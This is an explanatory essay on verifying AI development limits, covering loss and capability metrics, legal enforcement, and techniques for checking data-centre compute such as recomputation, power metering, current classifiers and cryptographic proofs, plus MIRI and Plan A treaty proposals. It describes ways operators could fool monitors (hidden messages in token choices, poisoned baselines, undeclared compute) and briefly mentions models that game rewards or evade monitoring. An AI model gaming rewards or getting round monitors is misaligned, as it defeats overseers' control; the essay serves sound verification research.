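OpenAI has published pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Outsiders cannot verify these figures (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Cotra and Denain find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, a limit set 0.05 below the current model's loss would have been more than two years away. If the acceleration is real, that limit is only about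 four months away, and companies would have little time to agree on what should happen when they reach it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test text is small.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures in response. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the offer to cooperate but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems, can make it far more capable without lowering the loss at all. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index:

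| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A limit that covers only pretraining could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

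Pachocki's essay had already conceded part of this. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses the essay acknowledges, including that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and that companies using different data are hard to compare. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, and near it a small improvement may mean a large jump in ability.

Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors based inside the companies. Kaplan would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. Kaplan's table is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but perplexity would still be useful as one measurement among several.

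### What courts add

Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish their compute shares where false statements are punished. They would begin with the safety frameworks that companies must publish under the California law SB 53, then move to financial reports or to a regulation with serious penalties. Chief executives and boards who could be liable for a false figure would probably have their own staff check it first.

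Securities law already gives companies some reason to disclose accurately, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Promises between governments carry no such risk. In the filing for its public share sale in November, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. TechTrenches is scornful about the pause but, because of the legal risk, believes that some delay did occur.

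An auditor can also compare a company's logs with its financial records. If Anthropic had kept 1.19 million H100-equivalents running throughout the first half of 2026, its spending on computing would come to about $1.70 per chip-hour. Leaving a fifth of the hours out of the log would raise the apparent price by about 25%, which an auditor could question. The comparison would not expose small omissions, because prices vary and Anthropic added capacity during the period. But a court can order a company, its bank and its cloud provider to produce their records, so the auditor would not have to rely on the company's records alone.

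American antitrust law is also an obstacle. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output under the Sherman Act, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Mowshowitz thinks the accord's promise of regular meetings is close to a waiver in practice, since the White House is unlikely to prosecute companies for talks it asked them to hold. Company lawyers may want a firmer assurance, especially as the accord does not mention pacing and a later administration could take a different view.

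Courts can act only if someone brings a case. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require safety frameworks, incident reports and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. It would make a single Commerce Department official responsible for enforcement and permanently override state laws. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that if that official had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could.

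### Could it cover Chinese companies?

American companies could probably start without China. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, whose best models are about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If both countries now use 66% of their compute for capabilities and only the United States cut its share to 20%, it would still use nearly five times as much compute for capabilities as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise concludes that such restrictions would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so they would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

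In a long slowdown, however, the advantage would shrink as China gained chips, and American companies would want to know what Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek were doing. The accounting could be extended to Chinese companies with few changes, since they could keep the same kind of log, convert their chips into the same unit and publish the same shares. The rest of the scheme depends on American law, and a judge in San Francisco who can punish a local executive for a false report has little power over one in Hangzhou.

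Beijing could order Chinese companies to disclose their computing use, but Washington would then have to decide whether to believe the reports. The Chinese government might want a company to hide its research, and might help it write the false reports that the government is supposed to punish. Beijing would have the same doubt about an American auditor. Both governments also have their own computers, which a rule for companies would not cover, so either could move the forbidden work to a military or intelligence site.

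The United States could make disclosure a condition of access to American chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It could then deny access to companies that do not disclose, without relying on Chinese courts, but those companies could still use Chinese-made chips.

Capability might be easier to measure from across the border than compute shares. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so American researchers can test a released model without asking permission, and can measure its perplexity if the company also publishes the version from before reinforcement learning. They would learn nothing about unreleased models, and Chinese companies might stop publishing if the results counted against them.

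A Chinese auditor at OpenAI or an American one at DeepSeek would learn more, but METR's report suggests this would be hard to arrange. Anthropic was unwilling to publish what was speeding up its research, and it would be unlikely to show that information to an auditor who might report to Beijing. The two countries would need a way to confirm a narrow claim, such as that a group of chips is serving customers and not training a model, without letting each other's staff read the logs.

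## Checking what runs inside a data centre without seeing its secrets

Engineers are building checks that each confirm one narrow claim about a cluster without exposing the models, code and customer data that the operator most wants to keep from a rival. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples: that a group of chips is only running models and not training them, that the model it runs has passed certain tests, and that a training run uses the agreed code and data.

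### Re-running a random sample

A computer that runs the same program on the same data should get the same result. Recomputation uses this to test an operator's account of its own work. The operator declares what its chips did, and a small cluster that both sides trust not to leak repeats part of it, an arrangement that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes. A full system would work in five steps:

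1. The operator records each piece of work, including the model, the input, the output and the time. The record stays in the operator's building.
2. Network taps copy all the data that enter or leave the cluster and compute a hash, a digital fingerprint of the data. The rival receives only the hashes.
3. The rival picks pieces of work at random. The operator cannot rewrite them at this point, because the data would no longer match the hashes.
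4. The operator loads the data for those pieces into the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes and runs the work again.
5. The rival learns whether the results matched, and nothing more.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* offers a design for the second step. The tap has to sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world and add very little delay, and both sides have to be able to trust or monitor it. The design covers clusters that answer outside customers' requests to a language model. The paper leaves the re-running, and guarding the buildings against secret transmitters, to other researchers.

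Sampling works because the operator does not know in advance which pieces the rival will choose. If a fraction $f$ of the pieces are false and the rival checks $n$ of them independently, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance takes about 3,000 samples. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, so checking a huge site need not take more work than checking a small one.

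The example site used earlier for satellite monitoring has 100,000 H100 chips. If each piece is one hour's work by a server with eight chips, the site produces 27 million pieces in 90 days. Re-running 300 of them takes 2,400 chip-hours, which a trusted cluster of 80 chips could finish in 30 hours.

The number of samples needed depends on the compute threshold. At this site, 1% of 90 days' work is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the strictest limit in any of the proposals. For a 95% chance of catching a violation of that limit, the rival would need about 930 samples, which would take roughly four days on the same 80 chips.

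Training is harder to sample than inference, because each server's work depends on numbers that thousands of other servers send it. The operator could save copies of the model at intervals, and the trusted cluster could start from one saved copy and try to reproduce the next. But repeating a whole interval may take as many chips as the original run. To repeat only one server's share, the rival would need a record of what the other servers sent it. Taps at the edge of the data centre do not capture that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions additional taps inside the cluster that could capture it, but they would have to handle far more data.

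### Why the same calculation can give two answers

AI models do not always produce the same output twice from the same input. Chips round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

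An AI chip splits each long sum among many small processors. How it splits the sum can depend on the batch size, meaning the number of requests it handles together. Different splits can give slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one a language model picks. Because the model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, the rest of the reply may change too.

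One solution is to accept results that nearly match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a cheating site could exploit this leeway by hiding messages in the choice of tokens, modifying the software or slipping undeclared work into a batch. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a hundred could be either of two words without failing the check. Each such choice carries one bit, so a site that sends out a trillion tokens a day could send about 1.25 gigabytes of hidden data past the tap each day.

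The paper instead proposes recording the conditions as well as the output. In its tests, two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers, each reproduced its own results exactly as long as the conditions stayed the same. If the operator logs the batch size, the trusted cluster can repeat the same additions in the same order. The rival can then insist on an exact match, and the operator can no longer blame a discrepancy on rounding.

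Some mismatches will still come from occasional hardware faults rather than cheating. If faults spoiled one honest piece in a thousand, a sample of 300 would include at least one spoiled piece 26% of the time. A single mismatch would therefore justify a closer look but would not prove cheating. A cheat could try to keep its false pieces as rare as the faults, but at the example site one piece in a thousand adds up to only about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 90 days, which is below even the strictest limit.

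### Work that never enters the record

Even if every sample matches, the operator may have left a secret training run out of the record. To rule this out, monitors have to show that the declared work used up the cluster's capacity, or at least that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The operator could respond by declaring deliberately inefficient software, so that legitimate-looking work would seem to need all its chips. Baker and colleagues list two relevant unsolved problems. One is estimating how efficiently a given cluster could do a given job, and how much power it would draw. The other is recognising code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

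Power meters can help because every operation uses energy. A meter on the supply cable is outside the chips, so the operator's software cannot falsify its readings. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. A cheating operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

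Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much could be hidden in this way. Their bound, $\beta$, is the largest hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the number format of the declared work:

$$\beta = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}} + s,\;\; \gamma\,(1-h)\right]$$

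where:

- $h$ is the fraction of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses.
- $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation.
- $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the lowest possible energy cost of a hidden operation.
- $s$ is the extra room that comes from not knowing exactly how much power goes to fans, idle circuits and other overheads.
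- $\gamma$ is how many times faster the hidden work can run than the declared work, because it uses a simpler number format.

The first expression is the energy limit, and the second is the time limit, set by the chips' free time. Suppose the declared work takes 40% of capacity and each declared operation uses between 1 and 2 units of energy. Suppose also that a hidden operation uses at least 0.5 units, hidden work runs twice as fast, and $s$ is zero. The energy limit is then $0.4 \times 1/0.5 = 0.8$ and the time limit is 1.2. The lower limit applies, so hidden work equal to 80% of capacity could escape notice. If monitors re-run the declared work and find that each operation uses between 1.9 and 2 units, the energy limit falls to 0.08.

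The measurements were made on Nvidia's A100 chips and follow this pattern. The table applies the resulting fractions to the example site's 100,000 H100s, on the assumption that the newer chips behave similarly.

| What the monitors have | Hidden fraction $\beta$ | Hidden FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, theoretical worst case | 1.16 | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| Power readings only, a cheating schedule that matches the honest energy use | at least 0.41 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
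| Power readings, re-running and every other restriction considered | 0.059 | 5 × 10²⁵ |

On these figures, a power meter alone would be of little use for enforcing a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The full set of restrictions would be enough to enforce that limit at one site over 90 days, but not a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which recomputation can confirm but a power meter cannot. A regime would probably need both recomputation and power readings, because each covers a weakness in the other.

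### Recognising declared work by its current

Total energy use shows roughly how much computing took place, and moment-to-moment changes in the current give some evidence of what kind it was. A chip training a model repeats the same cycle of calculating and updating the model, which produces a different pattern from serving customers.

Kimpson (2026) reports in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that two earlier classifiers learned from labelled examples to recognise AI training, with accuracies of 97% and 98%. Detection fell to as little as 43% against some disguises that were not among those examples. Kimpson instead tried teaching a program what the declared work looks like and having it flag anything else.

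The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip on Amodo's equipment, with a probe clamped around its power cable. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a model, ran one or sat idle. Some of the training was undisguised, and some was hidden in one of five ways, such as alternating it with customer work, running both at once or varying the timing of the training steps. The detection program had been given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained it. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden among customer work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that involved no training.

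These results are impressive, but the test was small. It used a model with only 168 million parameters and left out the disguise that did most to defeat the earlier classifiers. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would also produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Since a large training run uses thousands of chips together, monitors might respond only when many chips triggered alarms at once, but the experiment did not test this.

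A cheat might do better to tamper with the recordings of honest work that the program learns from. Kimpson set the alarm level from 340 five-second stretches of honest work. Adding 18 stretches of training, a minute and a half in all, made the program miss every stretch of one disguised run. The program still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on honest work, so it would have seemed to work in a simple test. Inspectors would have to watch the recordings being made to ensure that nobody trained a model at the same time. They would also have to return for several sessions, because recordings from one day matched the same work poorly on other days.

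An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. An undeclared physics simulation would set off the same alarm as a secret training run, so an operator would have to declare every kind of work in advance. That may be reasonable for a cluster that serves one model all day, but a research laboratory that changes its software every week would set off alarms constantly unless it kept inviting the inspectors back.

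A cruder method, which needs no classification, is to make large-scale training impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry replies to customers, which take a few kilobytes each, but not the updates to the whole model that chips exchange in ordinary distributed training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one update is about 200 gigabytes.

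A group of 128 H100s working alone would need more than seven months to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Monitors would only have to confirm that the links between groups were slow, which reveals almost nothing about the work. But the operator could no longer use those chips for legitimate training, and training methods that exchange fewer updates would weaken the restriction.

### Chips that report on themselves

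A chip could also keep its own record through confidential computing, in which it encrypts its work and signs a statement of which software and model it has loaded. Anyone with the maker's public key can check the signature. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually be less prone to error than any external device, because they operate where the computing happens.

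*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops this idea into devices called flexHEGs. Each has a "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and issues a receipt stating which data the chip processed and how. Other guarantee processors can combine many receipts for individual steps into a single, more general one, which might state that a training run stayed below $10^{26}$ FLOP and used no forbidden data. The rival would see only this final receipt. A flexHEG could also check whether the contents of a chip's memory match the declared work.

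All this depends on trusting the device's maker, as chip tracking does. Washington could order Nvidia to sign a false report or build in a way to read Chinese data, and American inspectors would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip that reported itself idle. Baker and colleagues propose scanning chips to check that their circuits match a published design, but they consider this an open problem. Scanning usually destroys the chip, so inspectors could examine only a sample.

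The data centre's owner is also a threat. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that confidential computing offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and is generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The summary concludes that reports from the chips are unlikely to be enough by themselves against a state that controls the data centre, and that external measurements are probably harder to manipulate.

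Some designers try to avoid relying on a processor that both sides must trust. A passive optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, can give each government its own copy of the traffic. Both sides can inspect the splitter far more thoroughly than a chip with billions of transistors. Each government computes hashes of the traffic on a device it built itself, and the two compare results. The operator can also monitor everything the rival's device sends out to confirm that it contains only hashes.

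Chips that report on themselves could also refuse to run forbidden work. This would turn a monitoring tool into an enforcement tool. Baker and colleagues would allow this only if several parties had to approve each action. Few governments would install a device that let a rival stop their computers, so a version that can only report seems much more acceptable.

### FlashProve

Recomputation requires the operator's secrets and the rival's software to be in the same room. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because the operator would do all the computing itself and hand over only a proof that it had done what it declared. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the usual time at hundreds of seconds per question for a model with a few billion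 parameters.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The operator first publishes a commitment to its model, a small file that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each reply, the operator can then produce a proof that the committed model generated that reply. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof.

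Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. A single H100 GPU produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads could check it in about 17 seconds. Preparing the model took 39 minutes and was enough for roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), so FlashProve is several thousand times faster.

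Producing a proof takes between 70 and 95 times as much chip time as it takes vLLM to process the same text. No company would pay for that on every reply, but an inspector needs only a sample. One H100 could produce 300 proofs in about 47 minutes, and the inspector could check them all in an hour and a half. If the operator had used a different model for 1% of its replies, the inspector would have a 95% chance of detecting it from those 300 proofs. Proving one reply in 10,000 would add only about 1% to a company's computing costs.

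The main obstacle is that FlashProve works on a different version of the model from the one companies run. That version uses whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds as it goes. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies a model had produced in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. An honest company would therefore fail a strict check unless it served the whole-number version to its customers. The check can allow some deviation, but that brings back the leeway that exact recomputation removes.

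The prototype has other limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while many conversations and most work by AI agents are much longer. The model must be a "mixture of experts", a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it must always choose its top-scoring token instead of picking with some randomness. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to produce the proof might reveal something about the weights. Anthropic has computer-checked mathematical proofs of the method's security properties, but these do not automatically cover the fast program that customers would use to check replies.

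*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for checking ordinary floating-point services, including those that choose tokens with some randomness. In calibration tests on five models, it did not wrongly reject any of about 3.8 million blocks and rows of calculations. The system still reveals the rough size and shape of the model. Anchuri and colleagues describe a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate result and then reveals only a few, along random paths from the output back to the input. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof and discloses a little more, but avoids most of the computation.

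None of this covers training, which most compute thresholds limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports measurements of proofs for training, but only for fine-tuning a small set of added parameters and for small-scale training with privacy protections. At FlashProve's ratio, proving every step of a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run would take at least 70 times as much computation as the run itself. Proving only a sample of steps could greatly reduce this, as sampling does for replies, but someone would first have to build a practical proof for a single step of frontier training.

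A proof that a reply came from a certain model doesn't show what else the chips were doing. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks such proofs could help regulators and auditors confirm a company's commitments, such as how it allocates its computing power. Proofs for a random sample of replies could support a claim that at least a certain amount of compute went to customers, but monitors would still need power readings or something similar to check whether the rest was idle.

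### Two pilots

Most of these methods have been tested only in the laboratory, if at all, and hardly any have been tested against an opponent trying hard to beat them. Two projects are meant to change that. Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200 GPUs. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing a model's outputs with those of a trusted re-run. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a machine has wiped its memory, which would show that no secret model remained on it.

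Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the monitoring, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results even when they are bad for the method. The red team's independence matters more than the number of chips, because developers who test their own monitoring tend to try only the attacks they built it to stop.

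Amodo's post describes both pilots but gives no results from either. The closest thing to a result is Kimpson's study of a single chip on Amodo's equipment, which suggests that classifying declared work is feasible but that the recordings used to do this are a weak point. A rack is also far smaller than a frontier cluster, so a test on a rack can show whether taps and re-running work together, but not whether they keep working across 100,000 chips with frequent faults and constant software changes.

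### What the rival still learns

If the trusted cluster returns only "match" or "no match", each check gives the rival at most one bit of information. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, at four bits each, come to 1.6 trillion bits, so the rival could not steal the model through 300 answers, which would give it at most 300 bits. Even a single bit can be damaging if the rival's software can choose what that bit reveals, so both sides would have to agree on the software in advance.

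The greater danger is that the trusted cluster might leak. It would hold real weights and customer data next to software that the rival had helped to choose. It could be small, perhaps a few racks, so guards could protect it much more thoroughly than a whole data centre. But the operator would have to accept that one successful attack could expose everything loaded onto the cluster.

The monitoring data can also leak information. If the taps send more hashes when the network is busy, the rival can learn when the laboratory is running large experiments. Daley worries about this kind of inference. The taps could avoid this by sending hashes at a constant rate.

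More detailed power readings can reveal much more about what a data centre is running. Calculating hidden compute requires little more than the total energy used over a period. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, and Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. A sealed device could analyze detailed readings on site and send out only alarms, much like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes the coarseness of such sensors as a possible advantage when two countries mainly fear leaks.

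These methods ease the trade-off most for a company or state that serves a known model from a known cluster. Exact recomputation, sampled proofs and slow outside links could together provide good evidence about that cluster at modest cost, while revealing little more than the size of the operation. The methods are much less suited to frontier training, because exact recomputation is harder, practical proofs do not exist yet, and the software changes too often for a fixed list of declared work. Negotiators who needed an agreement soon could reasonably start with clusters that only run models, and rely on inspectors and resident auditors for clusters that train them.

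Secrecy also limits which rules monitors can check. A trusted cluster can count operations, run agreed safety tests on a model or search its training data for a forbidden file, but it cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research, which is hard even for a company's own auditors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests something like having an AI agent examine the material inside the cluster and report only its conclusion. Both governments would then have to trust the agent's judgement, and the operator would have an incentive to look for wording that misleads it.

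### Work outside the monitored site

All these devices monitor only the data centres where they are installed, so they cannot detect a cluster that the state never declared, or chips that its companies rent in a third country. Armed forces may also refuse to allow taps in their own data centres, regardless of how much information the hashes conceal.

Monitoring known sites can still make a secret project less useful. Suppose an agreement required every model at a declared site to have a record of the training run that produced it. If a state trained a model in secret and then loaded it onto declared chips, the taps would record a large file that no recorded training run could explain. To avoid detection, the state would have to keep the model on its hidden chips, which might be too few to serve an economy or an army. They could still be enough for a small team that only wanted the model's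 help in building a better one.

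## Two proposals for near-complete monitoring

Two groups have described how governments might try to leave almost no room for a secret AI project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that would stop the development of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the deal at the centre of its *AI 2040* scenario, would let development continue slowly while the United States and China monitored each other's data centres. Both groups acknowledge that their proposals are unlikely to succeed.

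### A line at 16 chips

The MIRI draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to make it safe. The draft sorts training runs by size:

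- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval, and monitors follow the run.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The ban is strict by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about $5 \times 10^{24}$. People could keep using both models but could not train another on that scale.

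The proposal would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary eight-chip servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. They draw roughly 22 kilowatts, about as much as three home electric-car chargers, which is too little for a satellite to detect.

The reason for such a low limit is the time a small cluster needs. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s reach the banned size after

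$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}$$

seconds, or about five years. A rival would have plenty of chances to hear about a secret run that lasted that long. But the same two servers reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days, so their owner could easily carry out runs that legally need approval, with no monitor present. The 16-chip line protects the ban quite well and the approval rule hardly at all. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

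A cheat could also link many small clusters. A hundred of them would have 1,600 chips and cost about $50 million. If they lost little efficiency, they would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 18 days. If each site has a 3% chance of exposure over 90 days, monitors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site in 90 days, but only about a 46% chance in 18 days. The coalition would therefore have to know who owned small lots of chips as well as large ones, and whether one buyer was behind many of them.

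The draft relies on intelligence agencies and police in member countries to find existing chips. They would use sales records, mandatory reports, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). Scher and colleagues consider voluntary declarations insufficient because each government would assume that the other was holding chips back.

### Inspectors in place of technology

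Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would have continuing physical access to them, at least at first. They would begin by checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant features in the chips might later allow fewer visits and more kinds of work.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had made the case for relying on inspectors a year earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them, but that physical access could often replace the missing technology. For example, inspectors could count the chips today, install security cameras and return later to check that none have been removed, instead of waiting for a tamper-proof location check. They conclude that verification is probably feasible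 even if governments need it very soon, provided governments want it enough.

They are probably right, but the substitution reduces secrecy, because an inspector sees much more than a location check reveals. So the methods ready now are mostly the ones that states have historically been least willing to accept.

Inspection on this scale would also need many people, because it takes about five to staff one post day and night. If AI chips stayed in 5,000 buildings with one post in each, the coalition would need 25,000 inspectors. The draft would move chips into fewer places. If all 20.2 million frontier chips were in 500 facilities, 2,500 inspectors could staff one post in each. But concentrating the chips would also give each government a short list of buildings it could destroy to cripple the other's AI.

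Governments could avoid most of the exposure by switching the machines off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. An idle data centre reveals very little, and a power meter can confirm that it is idle, but it can't serve customers. For now, governments that wanted near-certainty would have to either expose a good deal or give up much of the use of their chips.

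### Restrictions on research

A ban on large training runs would not stay effective for long by itself, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP to train today would take $10^{22}$, and two servers could train it in 18 days. A violator with two servers could have the model even sooner by waiting a year and a half for better methods and then training for 11 months. That would take about two and a half years in total, compared with five if training started today.

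Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need little compute from the start.

The draft therefore prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. It exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work, few enough that officials could interview them and intelligence agencies could track them. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of prohibited research.

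This looks like the hardest part of the draft to monitor. A researcher can develop an idea on paper, and the list of approved methods helps only if someone later uses the idea in a declared run. AI agents now also start much of the experimental work at leading companies, so tracking skilled people covers less of the research than it used to. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that once an AI system can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more invasive measures. The draft concentrates on training because they hoped to stop before that point.

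### What the draft would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They also write that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They accept all this because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Readers who think the chance is far lower, or that a shorter pause would be enough, have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

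A government could also abuse its power to centralise computing, watch training runs and track researchers. Scher and colleagues think a race would be worse, because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

They also chose to let existing chips remain in use, which makes it easier to break the agreement openly. A country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more to start. Scher and colleagues rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement to prevent this. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. That might stop a small country, but it is much less clear what anyone would do if the United States or China expelled the inspectors.

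### Plan A

In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, bring AI up to the level of top human experts by 2035, pause there and start again in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains the reasoning. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text. The plan assumes that each government will cheat if it can, and most of its elements are there to make cheating visible or useless:

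- **Control of new chips.** Both governments decide who may buy AI chips, and each sends auditors to the other's factories. This is the easiest step, because so few companies are involved.
- **A register of old chips.** Officials trace existing chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects them to find about 98.5%.
- **Licensed data centres.** The chips move to "whitesites", where the rival's auditors can install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them. The devices would take one or two years to get ready.
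- **Public research.** AI companies publish how they develop and train their models. Data centres that only serve customers keep their work private.
- **A way to stop the rival.** Either government can halt the other's chips, and new data centres stand where the rival could destroy them.

Public research eases the trade-off between transparency and security, because an auditor who watches a training run finds little worth stealing if the company has already published its methods. Publication would also help trailing companies catch up, so no country would have a large lead to defend. In the scenario, dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier.

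Detecting a violation does little good if a government can't respond in time, so Plan A gives each side a way to stop the other. AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built up under it. Building data centres within the rival's reach would provide a backup if the software for halting chips failed or was removed.

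Monitors would have a harder job than under the MIRI draft because development would continue. The two governments would impose a ceiling on capability and raise it together, so monitors would have to judge how capable the models were as well as count FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how to measure capability.

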